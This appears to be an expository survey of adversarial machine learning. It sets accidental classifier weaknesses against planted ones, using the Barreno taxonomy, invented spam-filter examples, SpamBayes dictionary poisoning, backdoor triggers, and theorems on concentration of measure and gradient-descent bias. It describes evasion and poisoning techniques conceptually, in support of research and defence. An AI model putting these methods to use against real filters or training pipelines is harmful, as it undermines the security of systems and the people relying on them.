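# Accidental Vulnerabilities in Classifiers Trained on Benign Data

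## What makes a vulnerability accidental

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to spam or honest mail, or a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. An algorithm usually derives the classifier's rules from labeled examples, a process called training. The resulting program can work well in daily use and still have weaknesses that an attacker can find and exploit. Such a weakness is an *accidental vulnerability* if no attacker tampered with the classifier's training data, training procedure or finished weights (the numbers that training sets). An attacker can also plant a weakness, usually by *poisoning*, which means inserting or altering training data to change what the classifier learns, but sometimes by tampering with the training code or the weights. Planted and accidental weaknesses can produce the same wrong label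 on the same input, but they differ in who controlled the data, training procedure and weights, and when.

### Learning from labelled examples

Training starts from a set of examples x, each with a label y. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the common procedure as a search through a family of candidate rules for the rule f that minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f),

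where the sum runs over the training examples. The loss ℓ is large when the rule gets an example wrong. The term ρ(f) grows with the complexity of the rule, and λ sets how heavily complexity counts, which discourages the algorithm from simply memorising its examples.

In a basic spam filter, the rule is a list of weights, one for each word. Words that appear mostly in spam get positive weights, and words that appear mostly in legitimate mail get negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The possible messages whose total equals the threshold make up the *decision boundary*, the surface between the two classes. With a vocabulary of two words, this boundary is a straight line on a chart. With fifty thousand words, it is a flat surface in a space of fifty thousand dimensions. A neural network's boundary is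 curved and folded. The training examples occupy a tiny part of the space, but the rule gives a label to every point in it.

Developers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of correct labels on examples held back from training. This method relies on what Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption, that training data and later data come from the same distribution. If that holds, test accuracy is a good estimate of future performance, but an opponent breaks the assumption. Suppose a filter labels 99% of test messages correctly. A message drawn at random from ordinary mail then has about a 1% chance of being mislabeled. A spammer instead looks for one message that the filter mislabels and sends it a hundred thousand times. The filter may mislabel almost none of the mail that people ordinarily write and still mislabel an enormous number of messages that somebody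 could write. A larger test set does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of average accuracy on ordinary mail.

### Three questions about an attack

The standard vocabulary for such attacks comes from Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley. They published a first taxonomy in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), and the 2010 paper extended it. The taxonomy sorts attacks along three axes.

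*Influence* is whether the attacker affects training. A *causative* attack changes what the classifier learns, while an *exploratory* attack exploits mistakes that the trained classifier already makes. *Violation* is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets something hostile past the classifier, such as spam into an inbox, while an availability attack makes the system unusable, usually by getting it to reject legitimate input. *Specificity* ranges from targeted attacks, aimed at one or a few messages, to indiscriminate ones, which succeed with any error in a broad class. The axes are independent, so two values on each give eight kinds of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy as another kind of violation, in which the attacker uses a classifier's answers to infer confidential information used to build it.

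Only the influence axis bears on whether a vulnerability is accidental. Barreno and colleagues make it precise by describing each attack as a game. The defender moves first by choosing a learning algorithm H. In the exploratory game, a training set X then comes from a distribution that the attacker cannot affect, H produces a classifier f = H(X), and the attacker chooses the distribution of the inputs that f will face. That choice may depend on X and f, so far as the attacker knows them. In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a procedure that shapes the distribution from which X comes, and so can influence f itself. In both games, the defender's loss is the total penalty for the errors that f makes on the inputs it finally receives.

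Definitions of "exploratory" attacks have emphasized either probing a classifier or exploiting it. Huang and colleagues, restating the 2006 scheme, describe an attacker who probes a detector to learn about it or its training data. The 2010 paper defines exploratory attacks as those that exploit misclassifications, by probing or other means, and *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) defines them simply as attacks that exploit the classifier. In practice, the term now often refers to *evasion*, which means changing an input at the time of use so that the classifier mislabels it.

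The current official terms in the United States come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report with the same title as the 2011 paper. The report sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, with poisoning in training and evasion and most privacy attacks in deployment. It also lists what an attacker may control: training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, the source code, or only the ability to submit queries and read the answers. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the whole system, and black-box if the attacker can do little more than send queries.

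### A spam filter with invented numbers

A small example shows how differently two attackers can get the same message delivered. All the numbers in it are invented.

A linear filter blocks any message that scores above 0. A spam message contains "replica" (+2.5), "watch" (+2.0) and "discount" (+1.5), and its other words have no weight, so it scores +6.0 and is blocked. The spammer then adds five words: "agenda", "attached", "minutes", "regards" and "Thursday". The filter learned these words from legitimate mail and gave each a weight of -1.5. The new score is 6.0 - 5 × 1.5 = -1.5, so the message passes. This attack is exploratory because nobody tampered with the filter, and its weights may be a reasonable summary of the mail it learned from. Spam researchers call this a good-word attack, and several tried it on statistical filters in the mid-2000s.

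Suppose instead that the attacker mounts a causative attack by getting mail labelled "honest" into the training set. They supply enough harmless-looking messages about replicas, watches and discounts that training gives the three words weights of -0.5, -0.3 and -0.2. The original spam now scores -1.0 and passes unchanged.

The exploratory attacker needs to control only their own message. They act after training and need some idea of which words the filter treats as signs of legitimate mail, which they can guess from ordinary correspondence or learn by sending trial messages. They leave evidence in the delivered mail, where sales pitches end with out-of-place office vocabulary, but an inspection of the training set would find nothing wrong. The causative attacker has to get messages into the training data, under the right label, before the filter next retrains. Barreno and colleagues regard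 that timing as the main practical limit on such an attack. This attack leaves evidence in the training mail, if anyone kept it, and in the change to three weights between versions of the filter, but the spam that gets through looks like any other spam.

The remedy differs too. The owner of the poisoned filter can remove the causative attacker's advantage by discarding the poisoned messages and retraining. Retraining the other filter on the same honest mail gives "agenda" and "Thursday" their negative weights again, so the attack still works. Checking where data came from therefore defends against poisoning, but not against a weakness learned from sound data.

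The spam with five added words is an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it although its true class is unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more loosely, as any modified input that causes an error when the classifier is in use, and add that the change is often very small. A *trigger* is one fixed change that makes the classifier mislabel many different inputs. The five words are a trigger because they lower any message's score by 7.5, so any spam that scores +7.5 or less will pass once they are added.

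A model's response to a trigger is a *backdoor*. In the classic form, an attacker injects it by preparing the training data, then shows the trigger to the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first such attack to Gu and others in 2017, who pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. An attacker can also show the five-word tail to a finished model, but nobody prepared the training data to make it work. The model's response to it is a *natural backdoor*, which means a trigger response in a model that nobody tampered with. NIST's glossary doesn't cover this case, because it defines a backdoor pattern as something that works on a model "subject to a backdoor poisoning attack". Researchers who search for natural backdoors use "backdoor" for the behaviour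 alone, whatever its origin, and the two usages are easy to confuse.

### Ten messages in a thousand

Both attacks on the invented filter let spam in, but poisoning can also make a filter block legitimate mail. In the best-known demonstration, from 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how to make SpamBayes, a free spam filter then in wide use, block so much of it that the owner would stop using the filter.

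SpamBayes estimates how likely a message is to be spam given each word or other token it contains, such as a symbol or misspelling. It combines these estimates using a standard statistical method, then compares the result with two thresholds to label the message spam, honest or unsure. In a *dictionary attack*, the attacker sends spam emails that contain a vast number of ordinary words. Once these emails are correctly labeled as spam and used for training, SpamBayes treats ordinary words as signs of spam and can mislabel honest mail, which is full of them.

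The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 emails. In one set of trials, which Barreno and colleagues report in the 2010 paper, the training inbox held about 1,000 messages, of which roughly ten (1%) were attack mail. The trials then measured how the classifier handled the legitimate mail in the test set.

| Words in the attack mail | Labelled honest | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
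| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| An English spelling dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Common words from Usenet forums | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The last row is a theoretical limit, since no real email could contain every token. The Usenet list worked better than the dictionary because it included the slang and misspellings that people use. The share of spam the filter caught rose from 80% to at least 98% over the same trials, so an administrator who watched only that figure would have thought the filter was improving.

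In a targeted version, the focused attack, the attacker guesses some of the words in one expected email and sends spam that contains them. When the attacker guessed half the words and the spam made up the same 1% of the training mail, the filter labelled the target email honest in only 5.8% of cases and mostly marked it unsure instead.

The poisoner in the invented example needed false labels, but here every label was correct. The attack mail was spam and was labeled as spam, and the damage came from its wording. The attacker also didn't have to do anything when the filter was in use, and the victims were honest correspondents sending unaltered mail. So a training set with correct labels can still be poisoned, and a filter that fails on unaltered input may still have failed because of an attacker.

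SpamBayes is a simple filter and the inboxes were small, so the percentages should not be applied to present-day systems. But any learner that retrains on incoming material and treats words as evidence is vulnerable to the attack in principle.

### Cases near the line

Biased, mislabelled or unrepresentative training data can produce exploitable weaknesses, which are accidental if nobody arranged the flaws. Barreno and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Mahoney and Chan of a data set that the Lincoln Laboratory had prepared to evaluate intrusion detectors. The data contained artefacts that happened to differ between normal traffic and attacks, so a detector could learn to tell the two apart by the artefacts alone. A feature that predicts the label in the training data without defining the class is called a *shortcut*. An intruder whose traffic lacks the artefacts found in the training attacks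 has a good chance of going undetected.

An attacker can cause the same condition on purpose. In the red herring attack, which Newsome and colleagues described in 2006, the attacker adds a meaningless feature to all the malicious traffic that a virus detector learns from. The detector comes to treat the feature as essential to an attack, and the attacker then leaves it out. Someone who examined only the finished detector would find the same reliance on an irrelevant feature as in a detector that acquired the fault by accident.

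Individual examples of ordinary data can also harm a classifier. Barreno and colleagues found this while testing a defence against poisoning. For each of 1,000 ordinary messages, they trained small filters with and without the message, and rejected it if including it markedly lowered accuracy on a quiz set. No attacker had written any of these messages to mislead a filter, yet the procedure rejected 2.8% of the honest mail and 3.1% of the spam. A filter trained on the remaining messages caught 87% of spam, up from 80% before the removals. They suggest that some everyday messages happen to resemble the ones attackers design. That may be right, but correct recognition of honest mail also fell from 97% to 95%, so part of the gain could come from a greater tendency to label any message as spam.

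**Unvetted web data.** Developers of large models gather much of their training data from the public internet, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public data sets in use. If a model trained on such data has a weakness, it may be accidental or planted, and often nobody can establish which. The data is more accurately called *uncontrolled*, because calling it "benign" means claiming that no attacker altered it. Researchers who assemble and check their own training set are in a much better position to make that claim than those who download a finished model and presume that its makers avoided tampered data.

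**Retraining on attackers' mail.** Spammers write a large share of the examples that spam filters train on. Classifying this mail by its purpose is more useful than applying the strictest definition, under which no spam filter could ever have an accidental vulnerability. Spam counts as benign data if its author wrote it to sell something, such as watches, and the filter's owner collected it as a sample of spam, but it counts as poison if its author wrote it to influence training.

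The sender's purpose may be hard to see from the email. An email with ninety thousand words stands out, but Barreno and colleagues also imagine a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends an innocent message that says "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that checks only which words occur cannot tell the two messages apart, and a person reading the innocent one would see nothing wrong.

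Periodic retraining can turn an exploratory attack into a causative one. Suppose the invented filter uses its own verdicts as training labels. The spam with five good words got through, so it enters the next training set as legitimate mail and lowers the weights of "replica", "watch" and "discount". The spammer only wanted to get one message delivered, but has unintentionally begun to poison the filter. Attackers can also do this deliberately to systems that learn from live traffic. The 2010 paper describes how Chung and Mok attacked Autograph, a program that generated blocking rules against internet worms. Their attacking machine first scanned the network so that Autograph would treat it as infected, then sent packets that imitated legitimate traffic to a chosen site. Autograph learned to block that traffic.

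An attacker can plant a weakness by tampering with code or randomness, even when every training example is genuine. Vassilev and colleagues include control of the source code among an attacker's possible capabilities, and name the random number generator and third-party libraries as places to interfere. The risk is greatest when a developer hires another company to do the training, and theorists have shown that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor through the choice of random numbers alone. The 2010 definition of a causative attack mentions only control over training data. In this report, the term has to cover the algorithm and the weights as well. Otherwise, a backdoor introduced through a corrupted library would count as accidental because the data was clean.

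**Objects that appear together.** One line of research involves planted weaknesses, although its name suggests accidental ones. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) wanted to study backdoors whose trigger is a physical object, such as a pair of jeans, instead of a pattern pasted onto a digital image. Photographing thousands of scenes with and without the object is slow, so they looked for suitable pictures in two existing collections, ImageNet and Open Images. They drew a graph in which each point is a kind of object and each link represents the number of images that show both objects. They chose well-connected objects as candidate triggers, and for each one they picked classes that often appeared alongside it but seldom alongside one another. In Open Images, jeans appeared with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and skateboards, among other things.

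They then gave every image that contained the trigger the same wrong label, and trained classifiers on sets in which a fifth of the data carried such labels. On Open Images, these classifiers assigned 68% of the images with the trigger to the chosen wrong class and had 72% accuracy on images without it. Classifiers trained without the backdoor had 79% accuracy on ordinary images and assigned 0% of the trigger images to the chosen class.

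The natural co-occurrence made the attack unusually convenient, but the backdoor appeared only when someone changed the labels, so the attack was causative. The unpoisoned classifiers could still have natural backdoors despite the 0% result. Wenger and colleagues measured only whether certain objects led to certain labels that they had picked in advance, and did not search those classifiers for other triggers.

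## Proofs that apply to any classifier

Several theorists have tried to prove that every classifier has adversarial examples, no matter how it was trained. Such a proof would mean that the weakness comes from the task itself, so checking the training data, using a larger data set or improving the algorithm could not remove every accidental vulnerability.

Taken literally, the claim that every classifier has adversarial examples is false. A classifier that labels every picture "dog" has none, since no change to a picture changes the label. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, point out that this constant classifier is rather robust if 95% of the pictures show dogs and 5% show cats. It is right 95% of the time, and an attacker who makes small changes cannot lower that figure. It is also useless, because it never recognises a cat. The claim worth proving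 is about *nontrivial* classifiers, which give at least two labels, each to a non-negligible share of inputs.

### Concentration of measure

The proofs rely on a geometric fact called *concentration of measure*. In many high-dimensional spaces, any region that holds even a small share of the inputs is close to almost all the other inputs. If a classifier mislabels a small share of the inputs in such a space, nearly every input it labels correctly is close to one it mislabels.

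The calculation is simplest when every input is a list of n independent numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Suppose a classifier mislabels a share m of these inputs, and its mistakes fill a *half-space*, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface. Then only the direction perpendicular to the surface matters. An input's position along that direction is itself a standard normal number, whatever n is. If m is 1%, the surface sits at -2.33, because a standard normal number falls below -2.33 one time in a hundred. An input lies within distance e of a mistake if its position is below -2.33 + e. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal number falls below t, the share of inputs within e of a mistake is

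Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + e).

When m = 1%, half of all inputs (Φ(0)) lie within a distance of 2.33 of a mistake, and 99% (Φ(2.33)) lie within 4.65.

For a given error rate, no other shape of mistakes puts fewer inputs within a given distance of a mistake than a half-space does. Mathematicians proved this result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, in the 1970s, and *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) restates it. The formula is therefore exact for half-spaces and a lower bound for all other shapes. If the same 1% of mistakes is split evenly between the two extremes of the data, beyond -2.58 and +2.58, then 80% of inputs lie within 2.33 of a mistake, compared with 50% for the half-space.

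The number of dimensions, n, does not appear in the formula, but it determines the length of a typical input, which is about √n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and a list of 3,072 standard normal numbers has a typical length of about 55.4. A change of 2.33 is about 4% of that length, and a change of 4.65 is about 8%. With two numbers, the typical length is about 1.4, so the same changes would be larger than the input. With 150,528 numbers, as in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the typical length is about 388, and a change of 4.65 is just over 1% of it.

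Better accuracy helps surprisingly little. If the classifier makes one mistake in a million inputs instead of one in a hundred, half of all inputs still lie within 4.75 of a mistake, and 99% lie within 7.08. Cutting errors by a factor of ten thousand roughly doubles the first distance and increases the second by half.

The share m can also be the proportion of inputs that receive a particular label. If a classifier labels 1% of these inputs "cat", half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of one that it labels "cat". The classifier must be nontrivial because, for the constant classifier, the share of "cat" is zero and Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity, so the formula gives no finite bound.

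### Theorems that start from an error rate

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from normal distributions to any concentrated space. It uses a function α(b), which is an upper bound on the share of inputs that lie further than b from any region holding at least half of them. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows.

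Their theorem shows that if a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of a mistake. If the attacker can move inputs a further b₂, the share within reach of a mistake rises to at least 1 - α(b₂).

The first step follows by contradiction. Suppose that at most half of the inputs lay within b₁ of a mistake. The remaining inputs would form a region that holds at least half of the total, so all but a share α(b₁) of inputs would lie within b₁ of that region. Mistakes make up more than α(b₁), so at least one mistake would lie within b₁ of the region. But the region contains only inputs that are further than b₁ from every mistake. The second step follows from the definition of α, because the inputs within b₁ of a mistake make up more than half of the total.

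The theorem covers many textbook distributions, including inputs spread evenly over a sphere or a cube and inputs with independent features. In each case, the change an attacker needs shrinks relative to the size of the input, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs with 10,000 independent features, and an attacker can change any feature at will, the bound for independent features implies that the attacker can get 99% of inputs misclassified by changing at most 304 features in each. This bound doesn't cover features that record which words appear in an email, because words don't occur independently.

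The same geometry yields a poisoning attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues treat a whole training set as one point in a space, where distance is the number of examples that differ. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm would mislabel a chosen test input after training on 1% of possible honest training sets of 50,000 examples. An attacker who sees the entire training set can raise the chance of that mistake from 1% to 99% by replacing about 680 examples with other, correctly labelled ones. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes also used no false labels. Concentration therefore contributes to both accidental and planted weaknesses, because it makes mistakes easy to reach from ordinary inputs and bad training sets easy to reach from ordinary training sets.

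These proofs all assume that the classifier already makes some errors. An alteration counts as successful only if the classifier's label is wrong for what the altered input now is, and a perfect classifier never makes that mistake. Although no classifier of photographs is perfect, other theorists have tried to remove the assumption, because a proof without it would mean that even unlimited progress in accuracy could not help.

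### Theorems that need only two sizeable classes

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, consider images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that each image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. They make two assumptions. The classifier gives some class c at most half of the cube, which is true of at least one class whenever there are two or more. And the images that truly belong to c are not packed too tightly: their probability density never exceeds some number U, where a density of 1 means an even spread over the whole cube. Then a random image from class c is either mislabelled already or within straight-line distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

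1 - U · exp(-πε²) / (2πε).

(The published formula has 2πε² in the exponent, but the inequality behind it yields πε².)

The reasoning resembles the Gaussian case. Points with labels other than c fill at least half of the cube, so nearly every point in the cube lies within ε of one of them. The safe points, which have label c and lie further than ε from any other label, therefore occupy a tiny volume. The images in class c could still be concentrated there, but the cap on their density limits how many can be.

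Suppose ten classes divide the cube equally and each is spread evenly over its share, so that U is 10. The bound is then 93% at ε = 1 and 99.9% at ε = 1.5. Both distances are very small compared with the diagonal of a 3,072-dimensional cube, which is 55.4. A classifier that always gives the same label also satisfies the theorem, because it mislabels every image from the other classes.

*Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier* (Alhussein, Hamza and Omar Fawzi, 2018) uses a setting closer to real photographs. It assumes that a generator produces each picture from a list of standard normal numbers, and that the generator is smooth, so a small change to the numbers makes only a small change to the picture. The Gaussian formula applies to the list of numbers, and smoothness extends the result to the pictures. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, and a classifier gives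 some label to 1% of the pictures, then half of all pictures lie within 2.33 × L of one with that label. As Mahloujifar and colleagues note, the proof compares the classifier's answers before and after a picture is changed and ignores the true class, so it does not depend on the classifier's error rate. The bound is uninformative when L is large, and Prescott and colleagues object that generated pictures may differ from real ones.

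In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) derived lower bounds on the error rate under attack for two equally common classes by pairing up their inputs. Suppose the attacker can turn a cat picture into a particular dog picture. A classifier that labels the dog picture "dog" gets the altered cat picture wrong, and one that labels it "cat" gets the original dog picture wrong, so every classifier makes at least one error per pair. If the attacker can pair off 30% of the cats with 30% of the dogs, every classifier has an error rate of at least 15% under attack, even if it makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures.

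Dohmatob's bound shows a problem with leaving the error rate out of a proof. If the attacker has turned a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, "dog" is the right answer, and the new picture is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The theorem about the cube has the same problem. On data that satisfy its assumptions, either the classifier makes mistakes or the correct label changes within a short distance of almost every image.

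### Images are not spread out

Pal and colleagues point out that people recognise photographs correctly after small changes to the pixels. If photographs satisfied the assumptions of these theorems, human vision would be as fragile as any other classifier. So photographs probably don't satisfy all the assumptions, and the cap on density is the one most likely to fail.

In a class of dark images, every pixel value might stay in the lower half of its range. With 3,072 values per image, the class occupies a fraction 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷². The bound then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, almost half the diagonal of the cube. Photographs are much more constrained than this. For example, their neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, while images drawn evenly from the cube would look like television static.

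Shafahi and colleagues discuss this escape. If the images in a class lie on a thin surface inside the cube, their density is infinite. Adding a little random noise to every pixel gives the surface some volume. The theorem then applies to the noisy images, but it is informative only if their density is moderate. They also consider a classifier that may answer "don't know". It could assign labels only in a small part of the cube, but an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region, which would stop the classifier from labeling them rather than make it label them wrongly.

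Pal and colleagues formalise the objection. They first prove that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all the inputs in at least one class lie within a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure is a problem for robustness when data are spread out. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses the clearer term "localised".

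Localised classes are not enough for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small volume. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has a region that contains all but a share δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of its inputs lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ against all changes of size up to ε. This classifier assigns each class its region plus a margin of ε, with adjustments where the margins overlap.

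One of Pal and colleagues' examples uses the same kind of sphere for which Shafahi and colleagues proved a version of their theorem. The inputs in class 1 cluster around a single point P, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut 0.1 from P separates the classes. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 succeeds only against the tenth of class 1 closest to the cut and a small fraction of class 2, however many dimensions the sphere has. The earlier theorem remains true, but its bound gives no information here because the density near P has no upper limit. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists for such data, but they don't give a general method for finding it.

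### Measuring concentration in image collections

Whether real images are concentrated in the harmful sense is partly an empirical question. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to answer it in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* for standard collections, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes). They assumed that a classifier must get a given share of images wrong, and looked for the region where those mistakes would leave it least vulnerable. That region holds the required share of images and has as few others as possible nearby. The share of images in or near it is the lowest possible *adversarial risk*, which is the share of inputs that an attacker can turn into mistakes.

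Searching all possible regions is impossible, so they grouped the images into dense clusters, drew boxes around the clusters and treated everything outside the boxes as the mistakes. Two images counted as nearby if no pixel value differed by more than a fixed limit, a common measure in experiments. A limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Prescott and colleagues later replaced the boxes with half-spaces, which are optimal for some normal distributions. They tested both methods on artificial data where the Gaussian formula gives the right answer, 26.0%. Half-spaces gave 26.4%, while boxes gave 89.8%. The half-space estimates were also far lower on images.

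| Images and largest change per pixel value | Required error rate | Lowest adversarial risk found with boxes (2019) | Lowest found with half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The true minimum cannot be below the error rate, so on CIFAR-10 with changes of 8/255 it lies between 5% and roughly 6.3%, apart from sampling error. Concentration therefore forces almost no extra mistakes on a classifier.

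Actual classifiers do much worse than the estimated minimums. The 2019 paper compares its estimates with a well-known 2018 model hardened by adversarial training, which means training on correctly labelled adversarial examples. That model mislabelled 12.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 53.0% of images under attack. For the same ordinary error rate, the boxes gave a minimum of 29.2% under attack. On MNIST, the hardened model seemed close to the limit, with an adversarial risk of 10.7% against an estimated minimum of 8.3%. But the half-space estimate for nearly the same error rate was 1.8%, so the model's risk was well above the estimated minimum there too.

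These figures describe an imaginary classifier that has access to the true class of every image, altered or not, and makes all its mistakes at one extreme end of the data. Real classifiers make mistakes in more scattered places, and the two-ended example above shows that even modest scattering exposes more inputs. Prescott and colleagues say their classifier may not be learnable. Their result rules out one explanation for the weakness of image classifiers, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a robust one.

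### More pixels

If concentration of measure were the main cause, larger images should be easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that enlargement does not change how robust the best possible classifier is relative to the length of the images. Doubling the width and height doubles both the Euclidean length of every image and the change needed to fool that classifier. Yet classifiers produced by ordinary training became more vulnerable as the images grew, while adversarially trained classifiers behaved as the theorem predicts. The extra vulnerability must therefore have come from the training, not from the geometry.

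Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs of nearly the same dimension, 3,136 against 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They suspect that photographs have a worse fundamental limit because they vary more and so spread out more. The 2019 measurements are evidence against this, at least for small changes. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region of mistakes on CIFAR-10 that grew only from 5.1% to 6.6% of images when they allowed a straight-line change of 0.98. These measurements are better evidence than the comparison, which used trained classifiers and so cannot separate a limit in the data from a weakness in the training. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change.

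Enlarged digits contain no new detail, unlike real photographs at higher resolution. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reported results from shrinking high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, which varies the number of pixels while keeping the subject matter the same. As resolution rose, the volume that each class occupies shrank exponentially, so the data moved further from the conditions that the inevitability theorems require. Attacks still became easier, as the change needed for a fixed success rate fell steadily across different kinds of network, in both standard models and those designed for robustness. Forcing a particular wrong label took only a slightly larger change than forcing any wrong label, and this gap also narrowed with resolution.

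Concentration of measure predicts this trend, but the trend appeared in data that do not meet the theory's assumptions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but suggest either an interaction between geometry and the data or something in the design of neural networks. The enlarged digits favour an explanation involving the networks and their training, because enlarging the images did not affect the best possible classifier, yet ordinary training still produced weaker ones.

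Theorists have proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable for nontrivial classifiers on evenly spread or normally distributed data, and for imperfect classifiers on data with many independent features. Nobody has proved this for photographs, and the measurements suggest that concentration of measure alone will not be enough to prove it. An explanation of the weaknesses in real image classifiers has to account for how developers train them, and in particular for which classifiers gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to find among the many that fit the data.

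## Proofs about networks trained on clean data

Even where a robust classifier exists, training may not produce it. Another group of proofs therefore derives what kind of classifier a given training method produces for a given type of network and training data. These proofs assume clean data, so any weakness that follows is accidental. The networks are far simpler than those in use, and how well a proof applies to real classifiers depends on how realistic its assumptions are.

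### What gradient descent prefers

Most of these proofs concern a neural network with one hidden layer. Each neuron in the layer computes a weighted sum of the input values, w·x + b, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule has the name ReLU, and a neuron is active when its sum is positive. The network multiplies each neuron's output by a further weight v and adds up the results:

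N(x) = Σ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

The label is +1 if N(x) is positive and -1 if it is negative.

Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A common loss for an example with label y is exp(-y·N(x)), which shrinks as the output N(x) grows in the direction of y's sign. This loss depends only on the outputs at the training examples, not on how far those examples are from the decision boundary, so a network whose boundary passes very close to the data can have the same loss as one whose boundary is far away.

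A large network can fit the same training set in countless ways, and gradient descent reaches some of them much more readily than others. Theorists call this tendency *implicit bias*, because it comes from the training method and not from anything the developer wrote into the loss. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) characterised it for a broad family of ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network labels every training example correctly, further training makes the weights grow without limit, while the proportions between them approach a solution of the optimality conditions for this problem:

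minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ is the list of all weights and biases. Roughly speaking, training favours the smallest weights that still give every example a clear output. A network can satisfy the conditions without being the best solution, but the proofs below cover every network that satisfies them.

In a linear classifier, small weights are good for robustness. The distance from an input to the boundary is the size of the output divided by the length of the weight vector, so the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. In a network with a hidden layer, small weights no longer guarantee this, because many neurons with tiny weights can respond to the same change and together have a large effect on the output.

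### Nearly perpendicular training examples

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this can make training produce a fragile network when a robust one exists. An example based on theirs shows how. Suppose there are 10,000 training inputs, each with 10,000 values. Input i has the value 100 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The first 5,000 inputs are labeled +1 and the rest are labeled -1. Each input has its own neuron, whose output weight v equals the input's label.

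In the robust network, neuron i has a weight of 0.02 on position i and a bias of -1. On its own example it outputs 0.02 × 100 - 1 = 1, and on every other example its sum is -1, so it stays off. No change shorter than 50 can flip a label, because an attacker has to raise another position from 0 to 50 before another neuron switches on, or lower the example's own value by 50 to switch its neuron off.

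In the fragile network, the weight is 0.01 and the bias is 0. Its outputs on the training examples are the same as the first network's, and its weights and biases are smaller, so the implicit bias favours it. But on each example, all the other neurons are exactly at their thresholds. Adding 0.04 to each of the last 5,000 positions makes 5,000 neurons contribute -0.0004 each, which changes the output of a positive example from 1 to -1. This change has a length of only 2.83, and it flips all 5,000 positive examples.

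The theorem covers every network that satisfies the optimality conditions, not just this one. It assumes that all the training examples have length √d, where d is the number of input values, and that they are nearly perpendicular. The inner product of two inputs, which is zero when they are perpendicular, is the sum of the products of their matching values. If p is the largest inner product between any two examples, ignoring sign, then the number of examples m must be at most

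(d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

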